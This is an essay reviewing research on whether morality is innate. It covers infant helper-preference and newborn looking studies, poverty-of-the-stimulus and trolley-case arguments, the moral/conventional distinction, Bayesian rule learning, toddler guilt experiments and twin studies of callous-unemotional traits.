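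Researchers could test the video explanation by randomly assigning babies to watch a live show or a recording of it. The notes to *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), an episode of the podcast It's Innate, already give some reason to doubt that screens are the whole problem. They mention that Hamlin has recently struggled to replicate classic findings in the laboratory but not online. Babies tested online normally watch a screen too, so if screens were to blame, we would expect the online studies to fail instead.

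There is also no clear evidence that the babies needed to watch for longer. The original report said that babies who had habituated to the show were more likely to choose the character that helped or pushed up (53.29%, against 49.21% of the others). Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues (2025) withdrew that claim later that year in *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”*, because of how they had coded the two conditions, their statistical test described only babies in the control condition. When they recoded the data, they found no overall effect of habituation. The evidence against an effect is weak, though, because the data are only 1.73 times as likely if habituation makes no difference as if it does. The correction leaves the main result unchanged.

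### Five-day-old babies

A six-month-old has had plenty of time to learn. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian, Hamlin and colleagues (2025) tested babies four to seven days old, who had had almost none, at a hospital in Catania, Sicily. Each newborn sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen that showed two short animations side by side, repeating for a minute. The animations then swapped sides and ran for another minute. The researchers measured how long the baby looked at each.

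The characters were grey balls without faces. In the first experiment, one animation showed a ball moving up to another ball and stopping beside it, and the other animation showed a ball backing away. In the second, a ball halfway up a slope tried twice to climb and slid back each time. A second ball then pushed it to the top in one animation and to the bottom in the other. The control versions kept the second ball's movements but made the first ball an object that never moved by itself. The third experiment repeated the helping and hindering animations with new babies, following a preregistered plan.

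| Animations | Seconds looking at approach or helping | Seconds looking at avoidance or hindering | Babies who looked longer at approach or helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance | 44.5 | 25.1 | 14 of 18 |
| The same, with an inert ball | 30.6 | 30.8 | 8 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering | 45.6 | 30.1 | 14 of 18 |
| The same, with an inert ball | 31.6 | 37.5 | 6 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering, repeated | 45.2 | 28.2 | 14 of 18 |

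The newborns had probably never seen one thing help another up a slope, and they could not have seen anything like it in the womb. Geraci and colleagues add that people approach newborns both to cuddle them and to prick their heels for blood tests, so they are unlikely to have learned that approach is good. This is much better evidence against learning than the hill experiment provides.

The samples are small, but the two helping experiments together make luck an unlikely explanation. If newborns had no preference between helping and hindering, a split as uneven as the combined 28 to 8 would occur about once in 800 times. However, all the babies came from one hospital and had Italian parents, and one team did all the testing. The team excluded another 27 newborns under rules it had set in advance, 17 of them because they looked almost entirely at one side of the screen.

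A bigger weakness is that the researchers did not repeat the control condition for helping. They had planned to, but Geraci was moving to another university and lost access to newborns, a possibility they had mentioned in the preregistration. The third experiment supports the claim that newborns look longer at the helping animation, but it does not show whether they do so because one ball is helping another. The evidence for that explanation still comes from comparing two groups of 18 newborns.

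In the first minute of that control condition, newborns unexpectedly looked longer at the ball pushing the inert object down (22.8 seconds) than at the ball pushing it up (12.9 seconds). The difference disappeared in the second minute, but it suggests that newborns may respond to features of movement that have nothing to do with help. In the same experiment, the preference for helping also appeared only in the first minute, although in the third experiment it showed no such change.

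### Why looking longer is not yet evaluating

Newborns look longer at faces than at scrambled faces, and longer at a moving body than at a jumble of moving dots. Looking longer at one shows that they can tell the two apart and that it holds their attention, but not that they approve of it.

Researchers also interpret long looks in different ways. In the hill experiment, the babies saw an extra scene in which the climber approached either the helper or the hinderer. The ten-month-olds looked longer when it approached the hinderer, and the researchers took this as surprise. When newborns looked longer at helping, researchers took it as a preference. Either interpretation may be right, but we can't determine which one applies from the length of a look. Reaching is somewhat better evidence of liking, but newborns can't do it reliably, and ManyBabies found no preference for the helper when it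 measured reaching.

Geraci and colleagues say that the newborns' response may be social without being moral. A helper acts in line with another character's goal and a hinderer acts against it, so newborns might prefer to watch characters whose actions match, whether or not one of them benefits.

An even simpler possible explanation is that newborns may look longer at helping because they find continuous movement easier to follow, without understanding anything about either ball. In the helping animation, the climber moves upwards twice and the final push continues that movement, while in the hindering animation the push reverses it. The control condition can't rule this out, because the inert ball has no earlier movement for the push to continue or reverse.

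Researchers could fairly easily test whether newborns simply prefer upward movement by showing them a ball that seems to be trying to get down a slope, so that the helpful push goes downwards. Separating a preference for help from a preference for matching movement is harder. Studies of older infants, most of them near the end of their first year or beyond it, have done it with characters who try to help or hinder but fail. Those displays may be too complicated for newborns.

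Some evidence comes from animals that have had no chance to learn. Geraci and colleagues describe work suggesting that female chicks that had never seen anything before the test avoid an aggressor more than its victim. This makes an unlearned response to aggression more plausible in general, but the chicks may only be protecting themselves.

### Do babies judge character?

Research since the newborn study has not settled whether the preference is real in older babies. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, published in 2026, lists five earlier failures to replicate it, including ManyBabies, but reports a success. The researchers adapted the dropped-ball scene and measured looking instead of reaching. They suggest that this scene may produce a larger effect than the hill scene, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach for one of two objects.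 The babies had more trouble evaluating inconsistent characters, and the evidence that they could do so was mixed.

These suggestions are reasonable, but they came after the failures. If researchers can choose among several scenes and measures, some combination will probably seem to show the preference even if it does not exist. A convincing test would have many laboratories use the ball scene, record looking, and fix the analysis beforehand.

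Even if babies reliably prefer helpers, they may not be judging them as kind. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* (2026) considers the possibility that babies use help to work out who is close to whom. A baby who sees one character help another may conclude only that the helper cares about that particular character. Many experiments can't rule this out because the same character receives all the help. Better evidence comes from studies in which somebody behaves badly towards one person and then deals with another. Infants usually expect people to share equally, but these studies generally find that they stop expecting it of someone they have seen behave badly. That looks more like a judgement of character, but the children were between 14 and 30 months old, so they could have learned to make it.

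By that age they have learned a good deal from other people. *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions* (2026) cites a finding that infants of 12 to 15 months with at least one sibling expected fair sharing more strongly than infants without one. Perhaps having to share toys teaches children about fairness. The finding fits an innate disposition that experience strengthens, but not the idea that experience makes no difference.

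Benton and Lapan (2021), in *Moral masters or moral apprentices*, offer a connectionist alternative to what some nativists call an "innate moral core". In a connectionist account, a network of simple units learns by strengthening or weakening the connections between them. Babies could come to prefer helpers this way, by linking certain kinds of behaviour with pleasant outcomes, without any innate knowledge of morality. This is plausible for a baby of six or ten months but much less so for a baby of five days, so it matters a great deal whether the newborn result holds up.

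Ruffman and Kong (2026), in *A sociomoral quarrel*, reject the whole nativist interpretation. They review experiments on helping, fairness, aggression and empathy, and argue that each either has replication problems or does not require moral understanding. In their view, the first clear moral behaviour begins at around 18 to 24 months, when children recognise themselves as separate from others. A child needs this recognition to understand that somebody else is sad when she isn't, and to feel for them.

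Their criticism of the experiments is stronger than their argument about when morality begins. They count a child's response as moral only if she understands other people's minds, whereas many nativists are looking for something simpler that moral understanding might grow from. Even if moral behaviour does begin at 18 months, it could still be innate, as puberty is, but nativists would then have to base their case on how toddlers develop rather than on what babies prefer.

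A preference for helpers might not be moral even if it were innate. The abstract of the 2007 study describes evaluating others as a way of telling friends from foes, which would benefit a purely selfish creature too. Hutcheson distinguished valuing a generous friend from valuing a fertile field. The babies gained nothing from the help they saw, but they may have reached for the helper as the more useful companion, which would be like valuing the field. A choice between two toys can't show whether a baby is responding to the wrong done to the climber, as moral sensitivity would require.

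## Is there an inborn moral faculty, or do children learn moral rules?

By the age of three or four, children can say whether an act is wrong and whether it would still be wrong if a teacher allowed it. Researchers can infer more about moral judgement from these answers than from a baby's choice between two toys, but by then the children have had years to learn. Nativists who study older children therefore compare what the children know with what anyone could have taught them.

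### The poverty of the stimulus

Children follow grammatical rules that their parents cannot state. The linguist Noam Chomsky thought that the sentences children hear are too few and too ambiguous to teach those rules. He concluded that people have an innate language faculty, which restricts the grammars a child will consider. Philosophers call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, the stimulus being what the child hears.

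The philosopher Susan Dwyer and the legal scholar John Mikhail have applied the argument to morality. *The Linguistic Analogy*, which Dwyer wrote with Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser, sets out the hypothesis that a small set of implicit rules lets people judge an apparently unlimited number of actions, much as grammar lets them understand sentences they have never heard.

*Origins of Moral Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, gives the general form of the argument, simplified from the linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz. Applied to a moral distinction, it goes like this:

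1. Children acquire the distinction.
2. To learn it from experience alone, they would need certain evidence.
3. They do not get that evidence.
4. So they do not learn it from experience alone.
5. Children acquire things either from experience alone or with the help of something innate.
6. So something innate helps them acquire the distinction.

The argument depends mostly on what evidence children would need and whether they get it. Both are hard to establish, because we must know how much a good learner could do with very little evidence, and somebody has to record what adults say and do around the child. Pullum and Scholz complained in 2002 that even linguists had not produced one good example. The lecture notes credit a 2003 study with supplying one. Its researchers searched a large collection of conversations with infants for sentences that could have taught them the structure of a phrase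 like "red ball". The equivalent for morality would be a record of what adults forbid, praise and explain to small children.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that something innate helps children acquire the distinction, not that the distinction itself is innate.

The closest thing to an experiment in raising a child without moral guidance is an anecdote about Victor, a boy of about twelve who came out of a French forest in 1799 after apparently growing up alone. Once, after Victor had worked well for two hours, his teacher, Jean Itard, scattered his books and dragged him towards a dark closet. Victor had always submitted to punishments he deserved, but this time he fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard thought this proved that the boy had a sense of justice. The philosopher Jesse Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, points out that Itard had already spent a long time punishing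 Victor for stealing, so Itard may have taught him about justice. Victor may also simply have been furious at being punished when he expected praise, and Prinz says even rats can react violently to that.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Mikhail's best-known example is a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people say that a bystander may divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but that she may not push a man off a footbridge so that his body stops it. In both cases, her action would kill one person and save five. But the man on the footbridge would be the means of stopping the trolley, while the death on the side track would be a side effect.

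In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), Mikhail explains these judgements with two rules that he thinks people know unconsciously. One forbids intentional battery, which is roughly harmful contact without consent. The other is the principle of double effect, which permits an act with a harmful side effect if the good outweighs the harm, the harm is not the means to the good, and no better way is available.

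To apply such rules, people must be able to tell means from side effects. Mikhail, Sorrentino and Spelke (1998), in *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar*, proposed that people unconsciously represent an action as an "act tree", which shows what the agent does by doing something else. The bystander diverts the trolley by throwing a switch, and saves the five by diverting it. Killing the one person is a side effect, on a separate branch. In the footbridge case, she saves the five by making the trolley hit a man, so the battery is a means to her goal and is on the same branch.

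Mikhail and colleagues put cases like these to 125 people aged 18 to 60. The participants mostly agreed about which actions were permissible, but they justified their answers in widely different ways and consistently failed to state the principles that their judgements followed. Mikhail and colleagues inferred that adults cannot be teaching children these principles explicitly, and proposed that the principles come from an innate faculty.

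This inference leaves out other ways of teaching. A parent who can't state a principle may still get angrier when a child hurts somebody on purpose than by accident, and the child may learn from the anger. The participants were also adults, so the study shows what a theory of moral learning has to explain, but not how early children know it.

The distinction between means and side effects also explains less than the trolley cases suggest. In a large online study that Hauser, Mikhail and colleagues published in 2007, 85% of people accepted diverting the trolley and 12% accepted pushing the man. But these cases differ in other ways too, such as whether the bystander has to touch the victim. In two cases that differed only in whether the victim's body stopped the trolley, 56% accepted the harm as a means and 72% accepted it as a side effect, a gap of 16 points instead of 73.

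Sandra Pellizzoni, Michael Siegal and Luca Surian reported in 2010 that most three- to five-year-olds accepted hurting one person to save five, but not if it meant pushing that person. Young children may be responding mainly to the physical contact. An aversion to pushing people is much simpler than the principle of double effect, and children have plenty of chances to learn it.

Mikhail thinks his critics underestimate what children know. In *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008), he replies to the philosopher Chandra Sripada, who he says treats moral learning as picking up simple commands such as "share your toys". Mikhail holds that even young children's moral knowledge resembles a legal code, with abstract theories of crime, contract and responsibility for others' acts. If he is right, children would need far richer evidence to learn it than anything their parents tell them. But it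 is also harder to show that children have such complex knowledge than that they know simple commands. Mikhail himself wrote in 2007 that none of the evidence was conclusive and that together it gave "at least modest support" to an innate moral faculty.

### Hitting people and wearing pyjamas

The other main example is the distinction between moral offences, such as hitting another child, and breaches of convention, such as wearing pyjamas to school. Researchers have tested it in children many times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his collaborators began asking children about both kinds of act in the 1970s. Children typically judged hitting to be more serious, explained that it hurts the victim, and said it would be wrong even if the teacher permitted it. They thought wearing pyjamas was wrong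 only because there was a rule against it. Turiel and the psychologist Judith Smetana have each reviewed evidence that people draw this distinction across cultures, social classes and religions.

Dwyer argues that children cannot have learned the distinction between moral and conventional rules from their parents. Children begin to draw it between the ages of two and three, but parents do not explain it and they punish breaches of both kinds of rule. Parenting also varies a great deal around the world, yet children everywhere seem to end up with the same distinction.

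Prinz replies that parents do teach children the difference between moral rules and conventions by how they react when children break them. He cites studies in which parents of three-year-olds tended to assert their power and mention other people's rights when a child broke a moral rule, but reasoned with the child and appealed to social order when she broke a convention. Other research found similar differences in discipline in Japan and India. Playmates teach the difference too, since a child who comes to school in pyjamas gets teased, while a child who starts fights makes enemies.

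This is a good answer to the claim that children lack the evidence. It is weaker on timing, because the children Dwyer describes are younger than those three-year-olds. Prinz assumes that parents discipline younger children in the same way, but his evidence is mostly what he saw at a party with four toddlers. It is also possible that parents appeal to rights because children already respond to such appeals.

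Dwyer could reply that a child who learns not to bully has still had no lessons on axe murder or embezzlement. Prinz thinks adults' general instructions not to harm people are enough for the child to work out new cases. He asks nativists for an example of a moral conclusion that children reach without sufficient instruction, and says he knows of none.

Other critics doubt that the distinction is as universal as Turiel claimed. In *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007) noted that researchers had almost always asked about harms typical of a school playground. Their own online survey asked about cases involving adults, such as an officer whipping a sailor, either recently or 300 years ago, and physical abuse during military training, which the Pentagon either allowed or prohibited. Many people's answers depended on the date or the Pentagon's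 policy, even though someone was hurt in every version.

So people do not treat every harmful act as wrong regardless of authority. But their judgments may depend on more than whether an authority allows the act. If soldiers volunteer for brutal training that may save their lives, the harm may no longer seem unjust. People who accept the whipping may be excusing an officer who grew up with the practice. The study's participants were also adults, who could have learned such exceptions long after acquiring a simpler distinction.

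In *Moral judgment as a natural kind*, Kumar (2015) defends the distinction by arguing that people think of moral wrongs as serious, general, objective and independent of authority. Prinz finds exceptions to such lists. Eating the last biscuit without offering to share it is morally wrong but trivial, while going to work naked is a serious breach of a mere convention. Some Jews regard their dietary laws as binding only because God commanded them. These examples are a problem if the features must always occur together, but not if they only tend to. A tendency may be all that nativists need, but children could also pick it up from adults.

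### A first draft of morality

Moral foundations theory makes a weaker claim than Mikhail's. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004 that people are innately prepared to have moral feelings about four kinds of situation, involving suffering, hierarchy, reciprocity and purity. Later versions of the theory list more. By "innate", its supporters mean "organized in advance of experience", a definition they take from the psychologist Gary Marcus. On this view, children are born with moral tendencies that their culture then modifies. For instance, Hindu children who learn to bow to their elders come to care more about respect than children in places where people don't bow.

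The theory fits the variety of human morality much better than a set of fixed rules does. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and neither gets any if the other refuses. Prinz reports that Western players offer 45% on average, while the Machiguenga of Peru offered 26% on average and most often 15%. If people are born ready to care about fairness, each society can still decide what counts as a fair share.

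But if culture can edit the draft without limit, almost any adult morality is compatible with the theory. Prinz makes a similar objection to the idea of an innate rule against harm that allows each culture its own exceptions. A rule to avoid harm except when harm is acceptable has no content, since any other verb could replace "harm" and the rule would still be true. To avoid this problem, supporters of moral foundations theory need to say which edits should be difficult.

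Prinz also thinks that ordinary emotions could produce the same categories. People naturally find rotten meat and bodily fluids disgusting. If a society wants to condemn some sexual practice, it can stress the resemblance to those things and teach people to be ashamed of it. People will then moralise purity, although only the disgust was inborn. This is plausible, but Prinz offers it as a possibility and does not show that children acquire purity rules this way.

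### By-products, apprentices and gadgets

Prinz thinks morality as a whole arises like this. He compares it to circus fleas that seem to play catch. The trainer coats a ball in a chemical the fleas dislike, so they keep knocking it away. The fleas have an innate response to the chemical, but not an innate ability to play catch.

He suggests that morality is a by-product of four other things. People have ordinary emotions, which parents can attach to misdeeds by punishing them. They have emotions about emotions, such as guilt at not feeling sorry. They can take the perspective of a stranger and so feel angry on a victim's behalf. They also have useful dispositions, such as returning favours. Since every society also needs to prevent theft and violence, they all end up with a morality.

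Prinz's definition of "innate" is stricter than the usual one, because he counts a psychological trait as innate only if people acquire it through mechanisms dedicated to it. If every child came to feel guilty about hurting others without learning to, because fear and sympathy happened to combine that way, Prinz would still call the guilt a by-product rather than an innate trait. His argument is therefore stronger against a special moral faculty than against an innate basis for morality. He himself says that people may be biologically prone to care about one another.

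In a 2010 reply to moral nativism, the philosopher Kim Sterelny agreed that moral thinking develops reliably and is probably an adaptation, but he thought that adults make it reliable by organising what children experience. Children grow up among stories, games, chores and quarrels that adults help them interpret, much as apprentices learn in a workshop that a master has arranged. If he is right, we cannot judge the poverty of the stimulus by counting explicit moral lessons. Debate rarely changes anyone's grammar, and Sterelny thought that comparing morality with grammar neglects how much people argue about right and wrong.

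In *Is morality a gadget?* (2019), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes asks whether morality is a "gadget", her term for a skill that each generation builds from older inherited parts using information from the previous generation. Reading is a clear example. After about a year with the research, she reported that she could not tell whether morality is one, partly because psychologists too readily treat abilities that appear early as innate.

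Heyes distinguishes learning about people from learning from them. A child learns to recognise faces by looking at them, even if the people she looks at are bad at recognising faces themselves. But she can't learn to read aloud from someone who is illiterate. Morality is like reading if what the child learns depends on what adults already believe.

Adults can teach morality without intending to. A father who cares about sharing will look upset when his daughter hoards her toys, and Heyes describes his morality as "leaking" to her. In a study Heyes cites, parents looking at a picture book with their children were equally likely to say that a character should help members of her own group and outsiders, but they mentioned fairness more often when explaining why she should help her own group. The parents were probably unaware of the difference. This could explain how four-year-olds come to think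 that people owe more to their own group, and it counters Mikhail's inference that people can't teach principles they can't state. Heyes adds that researchers still need to observe children at home far more, because a model of learning shows only how children could learn morality.

### Learning a narrow rule from five examples

Shaun Nichols, Alisabeth Ayars and colleagues have proposed a model in which children infer the limits of moral rules statistically. The model draws on research into how children learn words. If a child hears a new word three times, each time for a Dalmatian, she will probably conclude that it means "Dalmatian" rather than "dog", because three randomly chosen dogs are unlikely to all be Dalmatians.

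Suppose a child is choosing between two rules. The narrow rule forbids hurting people, and there are 10 kinds of act that break it. The wide rule also forbids standing by while somebody gets hurt, and there are 20 kinds of conduct that break it, including the same 10. The child sees adults scold people five times, always for hurting somebody. Both rules fit what she has seen. But if each scolding is a random example of what the rule forbids, each particular example has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the wide one. For five examples, the ratio is

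(1/10)⁵ ÷ (1/20)⁵ = 2⁵ = 32

so the evidence favours the narrow rule by 32 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, the child should multiply this by the odds she started with. If she thought the two rules equally likely, the probability of the narrow rule is now 32/33, or about 97%. If she began by thinking the wide rule eight times as likely, the odds are still 4 to 1 in favour of the narrow one.

This child infers that standing by is permitted, though nobody has told her so, because somebody would probably have got into trouble for it if it were forbidden. This weakens the argument from the poverty of the stimulus, since children may need much less evidence than nativists assumed to learn that causing harm is worse than allowing it.

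The calculation works only if the scoldings are a fair sample of what the rule forbids. Hitting is noisy, but parents may not notice a child who quietly watches a fight, in which case the absence of scoldings for standing by is weak evidence that the rule allows it. The distinction between means and side effects is also harder to learn this way, because parents scold children for side effects the children should have foreseen, such as waking the baby with a noisy game. Even one such scolding is strong evidence against a rule that covers only harm used as a means.

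The child also needs candidate rules to choose from. She must already distinguish doing from allowing, though she could have learned this from everyday nonmoral events. Nativists might say that she is innately biased towards rules about what people do. But Ayars and Nichols reported in 2017 that adults who had just learned three rules against allowing something to happen were more likely to think that a new rule forbade allowing too. Experience can therefore shift the bias, although experiments with adults can't show where it came from.

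Most importantly, the calculation does not explain why the child cares. She could use the same reasoning to work out the rules of a card game or what annoys a neighbour she dislikes.

### Innate rules and an innate readiness to learn and to mind

If certain moral rules are innate, children should resist learning rules that conflict with them. For example, a community might punish people more severely for harmful side effects than for harm they use as a means. If the principle of double effect is innate, children there should at first mistakenly treat harm used as a means as worse, and they might never find the local rule natural. If children have only an innate readiness to learn rules, they should learn this one about as easily as ours.

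A readiness to care about what is forbidden is different again, because a child might learn exactly what adults forbid and be indifferent to it. This readiness may be based on distress at other people's distress. Many psychologists think this response is innate, but Heyes thinks that babies may learn it by hearing themselves cry when they are upset. She cites a 1971 study in which newborns cried more at recordings of their own crying than at another newborn's, which is hard to explain if the response evolved as concern for others. In another experiment, adults smiled while seeing somebody grimace, and grimaced while seeing somebody smile. After just 16 such occasions, they were more likely to smile at a grimace. Experience can therefore easily alter the response in adults, but that doesn't show the response is learned, because people can retrain innate responses too.

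Even if the distress is innate, it may not be concern. Prinz suggests that another creature's scream is unpleasant because it signals danger. Rats stop pressing a lever for food if they see another rat getting shocks as they press it, but they soon start again. In Prinz's view, a feeling becomes moral only when a person is disposed to blame both others and herself for an act. Parents may have to teach children to blame in this way, using whatever sympathy and fear the children already have. If some children have much weaker sympathy and fear, they should be able to learn the rules as well as other children and still not mind breaking them.

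## How do guilt and conscience develop, and why do some people have so little?

Children differ in how much they mind breaking a rule well before they can explain why it is wrong. Some two-year-olds freeze and look away after damaging something that belongs to an adult, while others carry on playing. Psychologists have followed such children for years to find out whether the untroubled ones grow up with less conscience. They have also studied twins and adopted children to learn where the difference comes from.

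### The broken toy

Guilt is hard to study in a laboratory because it has no facial expression of its own and researchers can't ask young children to do real harm. So Grazyna Kochanska, a psychologist at the University of Iowa, adapted an earlier method in which children only believe they have done harm.

Kim, Kochanska and colleagues describe the procedure in *Developmental trajectory from early responses to transgressions to future antisocial behavior*. A woman hands the child a toy boat, says it is special to her, and asks the child to be very careful with it. The researchers have rigged the boat to fall apart soon after the child touches it. The woman expresses mild regret, sits quietly for a minute, and then asks what happened and who did it. She leaves the room for half a minute to "fix" the boat, returns with an identical one, and reassures the child that the damage was not their fault.

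Coders then go through the video in five-second segments. They note whether the child looks away, bites her lips, squirms or hunches her shoulders, and they rate how affected she seems overall, from oblivious to strongly uneasy. *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006) reports that coders have also recorded confessions, apologies and self-blame. These reactions tend to occur together, so the researchers combine them into a single guilt score.

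Kochanska and her colleagues put 106 children through these mishaps at 22, 33 and 45 months for *Guilt in young children* (2002). Children who reacted strongly at one age tended to do so at the next. Across her studies, the correlation between successive assessments of conscience is typically between .3 and .6. If scores are normally distributed, 60 to 70% of the children in the upper half at one age will still be there at the next, compared with 50% by chance.

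Most signs of guilt declined as the children got older, although bodily tension increased. Perhaps older children hide their feelings better, or realise sooner that a broken toy may not be their fault.

The children who showed more guilt were less likely to break rules at 56 months. Kochanska tests this by leaving children alone with attractive toys that their mother has forbidden, or with a game that they can hardly win without cheating. Kochanska, Barry and colleagues (2009), in *Guilt and Effortful Control*, followed two groups of 57 and 99 children. Among the less guilt-prone, children with better self-control were less disruptive later. Guilt-prone children behaved about equally well whatever their self-control. A child who feels little guilt may therefore keep out of trouble through self-control, and her behaviour wouldn't show how little conscience she had.

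It is also unclear whether the coders are measuring guilt. Kim and colleagues avoid the word and call the reaction "tense discomfort", because they doubt that anyone can yet tell guilt from shame or embarrassment in a toddler. Guilt, as defined here, inclines a person to repair the harm. Yet in their main study, of 102 families, children who showed more discomfort made fewer attempts to put the toy back together (a correlation of −.25). Attempts at repair also did not predict later behaviour. Children with an insecure attachment to their mothers showed more discomfort. We would expect discomfort to be linked to both fewer repair attempts and insecure attachment if some of it were fear of an angry adult.

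*The early emergence of guilt-motivated prosocial behavior* (2016) separates guilt from sympathy more cleanly. The researchers varied whether a mishap harmed someone and whether the child had caused it. The 64 three-year-olds did most to repair the damage when they had caused it and it had harmed someone. The 62 two-year-olds did more to repair it whenever someone was harmed, whoever had caused it, so they seemed to feel sympathy but not yet guilt. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, likewise say that children show guilt over their own misbehaviour by their third birthday. The youngest children in Kochanska's experiment may have felt something that later develops into guilt.

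Lack of discomfort is a poor predictor of how a particular child will behave later. In the main study, Kim and colleagues compared children's discomfort at 38 months with their parents' ratings of antisocial behaviour between the ages of six and a half and eight. Among all the children, the correlation was −.17, too small to distinguish from chance. Less discomfort predicted worse behaviour only in children who had been insecurely attached at 15 months, meaning that they did not readily turn to the parent for comfort after a short separation. In these families, parents put more pressure on children who seemed unbothered, and that pressure predicted worse behaviour.

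A second study, of 186 low-income mothers and their toddlers, had a similar result. The correlation was −.21, which accounts for about 4% of the differences in behaviour, and the link held only for toddlers whose mothers were relatively unresponsive.

### Fearful and fearless children

In the 2002 study, children who were easily frightened showed more guilt, and children whose mothers relied on threats and force showed less. Kochanska thinks the two findings are connected. A fearful child already feels uneasy after doing something wrong, so a calm explanation is enough for her to link the unease with what she did. If her mother shouts, she may become too upset or resentful to take in the explanation.

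A fearless child hardly reacts to a calm explanation. If his mother pressed him hard enough to get a reaction, he would probably be angry with her by then. Kochanska suggests that he needs a different reason to care what his parents want, namely that he trusts them and enjoys being with them.

To test this, Kochanska followed 103 children from the age of two or three (*Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments*, 1997). In this line of research, observers judge fearfulness by how children respond to unfamiliar and slightly threatening things, for example how long they take to approach a stranger or a new toy. Among the fearful children, those whose mothers used gentle discipline had a stronger conscience at four. Among the fearless children, secure attachment and a responsive mother predicted a stronger conscience at both four and five. Overall, the results fitted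 the theory less well at five than at four.

Kochanska and Aksan report that the pattern also appeared when researchers measured fearfulness by changes in the skin's electrical conductance. But Kochanska, Aksan and Joy (2007), in *Children's Fearfulness as a Moderator of Parenting in Early Socialization*, found limits to the pattern in two further studies. A good relationship with the mother again helped relatively fearless children, but a good relationship with the father did not. The results also depended on measuring the child and the parents in the child's second year. For fearful children, the clearest finding was that forceful discipline from fathers predicted poor results, which is not quite the same as finding that gentle discipline from mothers predicts good ones.

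The samples are small for a theory of this kind. Suppose a researcher splits 100 children into 50 fearful and 50 fearless ones, and gentle discipline is uncorrelated with conscience in the fearless group. The correlation in the fearful group would have to be about .38 for the difference between the groups to be statistically significant. Few correlations between parenting and children's behaviour are that high, so studies of this size will miss many real differences and exaggerate some of those they find. Kochanska's laboratory also did most of this work, with families from one part of the American Midwest.

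If she is right, conscience grows partly out of feelings that have nothing to do with morality, such as a child's wariness of strangers. This fits Prinz's view that morality is a by-product of ordinary emotions better than it fits the idea of a dedicated moral faculty. Nativists can point out that children with opposite temperaments still develop a conscience, as we would expect of a trait that develops reliably, but they do so only if their upbringing suits their temperament.

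None of these studies shows that parenting causes the difference. Warm mothers may pass on genes that make their children considerate, and considerate children are easier to treat warmly. In the study of low-income families, the researchers tested for a causal effect by randomly assigning mothers to about ten weeks of either child-centred play or their usual play. Afterwards, the two groups of children did not differ in their discomfort over broken toys or in their behaviour. Ten weeks of play is a weak test of the effect of years of warmth, but the result does not support the idea that parenting is easy to change and conscience easy to strengthen.

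### Twins and what heritability measures

Twin studies try to separate the contribution of genes from that of upbringing. Identical twins have practically the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar surroundings, any extra resemblance between identical twins must come from their genes. The simplest estimate of heritability is

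h² = 2(r_MZ − r_DZ)

where r_MZ is the correlation between identical twins and r_DZ the correlation between fraternal twins. If identical twins correlate at .65 and fraternal twins at .35, heritability is 2 × .30 = .60. Subtracting this from .65 leaves .05 for surroundings that make twins alike, such as the family's income. The remaining .35 comes from experiences that the twins do not share and from errors of measurement.

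In *Evidence for substantial genetic risk for psychopathy in 7-year-olds* (2005), Essi Viding and colleagues applied this reasoning to callous-unemotional traits, meaning low guilt, low empathy and shallow feeling. Teachers rated 3,687 pairs of twins at the end of the children's first school year. The researchers then selected same-sex pairs in which at least one twin scored 1.3 standard deviations or more above the mean, roughly the top tenth of children.

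To analyse extreme scores, researchers look at the twins of very callous children. If genes matter, identical twins should be nearly as callous, and fraternal twins should be closer to average. Viding used this comparison to estimate that genetic differences accounted for about 67% of the gap between the callous group and the average child. For antisocial behaviour, the figure was 81% in children who were also callous, but 30% in children who were not. So children may misbehave for different reasons. According to *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents*, a later review of nine publications found heritabilities for callous-unemotional traits of between 42 and 68%.

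Callous-unemotional scores combine low guilt with low empathy, so they don't give a separate figure for either. Ariel Knafo and colleagues studied empathy directly in 2008 by watching how 409 pairs of young twins reacted when their mother or an experimenter pretended to be in pain. Between 14 and 36 months, the influence of genes on the children's reactions grew, while that of their shared home shrank.

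Results for moral foundations, the broad moral concerns that Haidt and Joseph consider innate, are less consistent. In 2017, Kevin Smith and colleagues found little evidence that they were heritable. In 2022, Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates reported that genes explained 49% of the differences between people in concern for individuals (harm and fairness) and 66% in concern for loyalty, authority and purity. The later study's statistical method may explain part of the contrast, because it extracts what several questionnaire scales have in common and so removes much of the measurement error that would otherwise lower the estimate.

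High heritability does not show that a trait is innate. Callousness could be highly heritable even if every child has to learn to feel guilt, because genes may make that learning harder for some children.

Heritability also depends on how much people's surroundings vary. Suppose genetic differences contribute 30 units of variance to callousness and differences in experience contribute 20. Heritability is then 30/50, or 60%. If parents became more alike, so that differences in experience contributed only 10 units, heritability would rise to 30/40, or 75%, even though no one's genes had changed.

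The genetic share may even include effects of parenting. A fearless boy may provoke harsher discipline, which makes him more callous. His identical twin is equally fearless and provokes the same treatment, so the result counts as genetic in a twin study. The boys' parents could still prevent the added callousness by responding differently.

### What happens when parents differ

Researchers can study parenting with genes held constant by comparing identical twins whose parents treat them differently. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of research on early conduct problems, describes a study in which the twin who received harsher treatment was more aggressive and more callous. The twin who received less warmth was more callous but no more aggressive. This suggests that warmth is linked specifically to callousness, although a parent may also have become colder towards the more callous twin.

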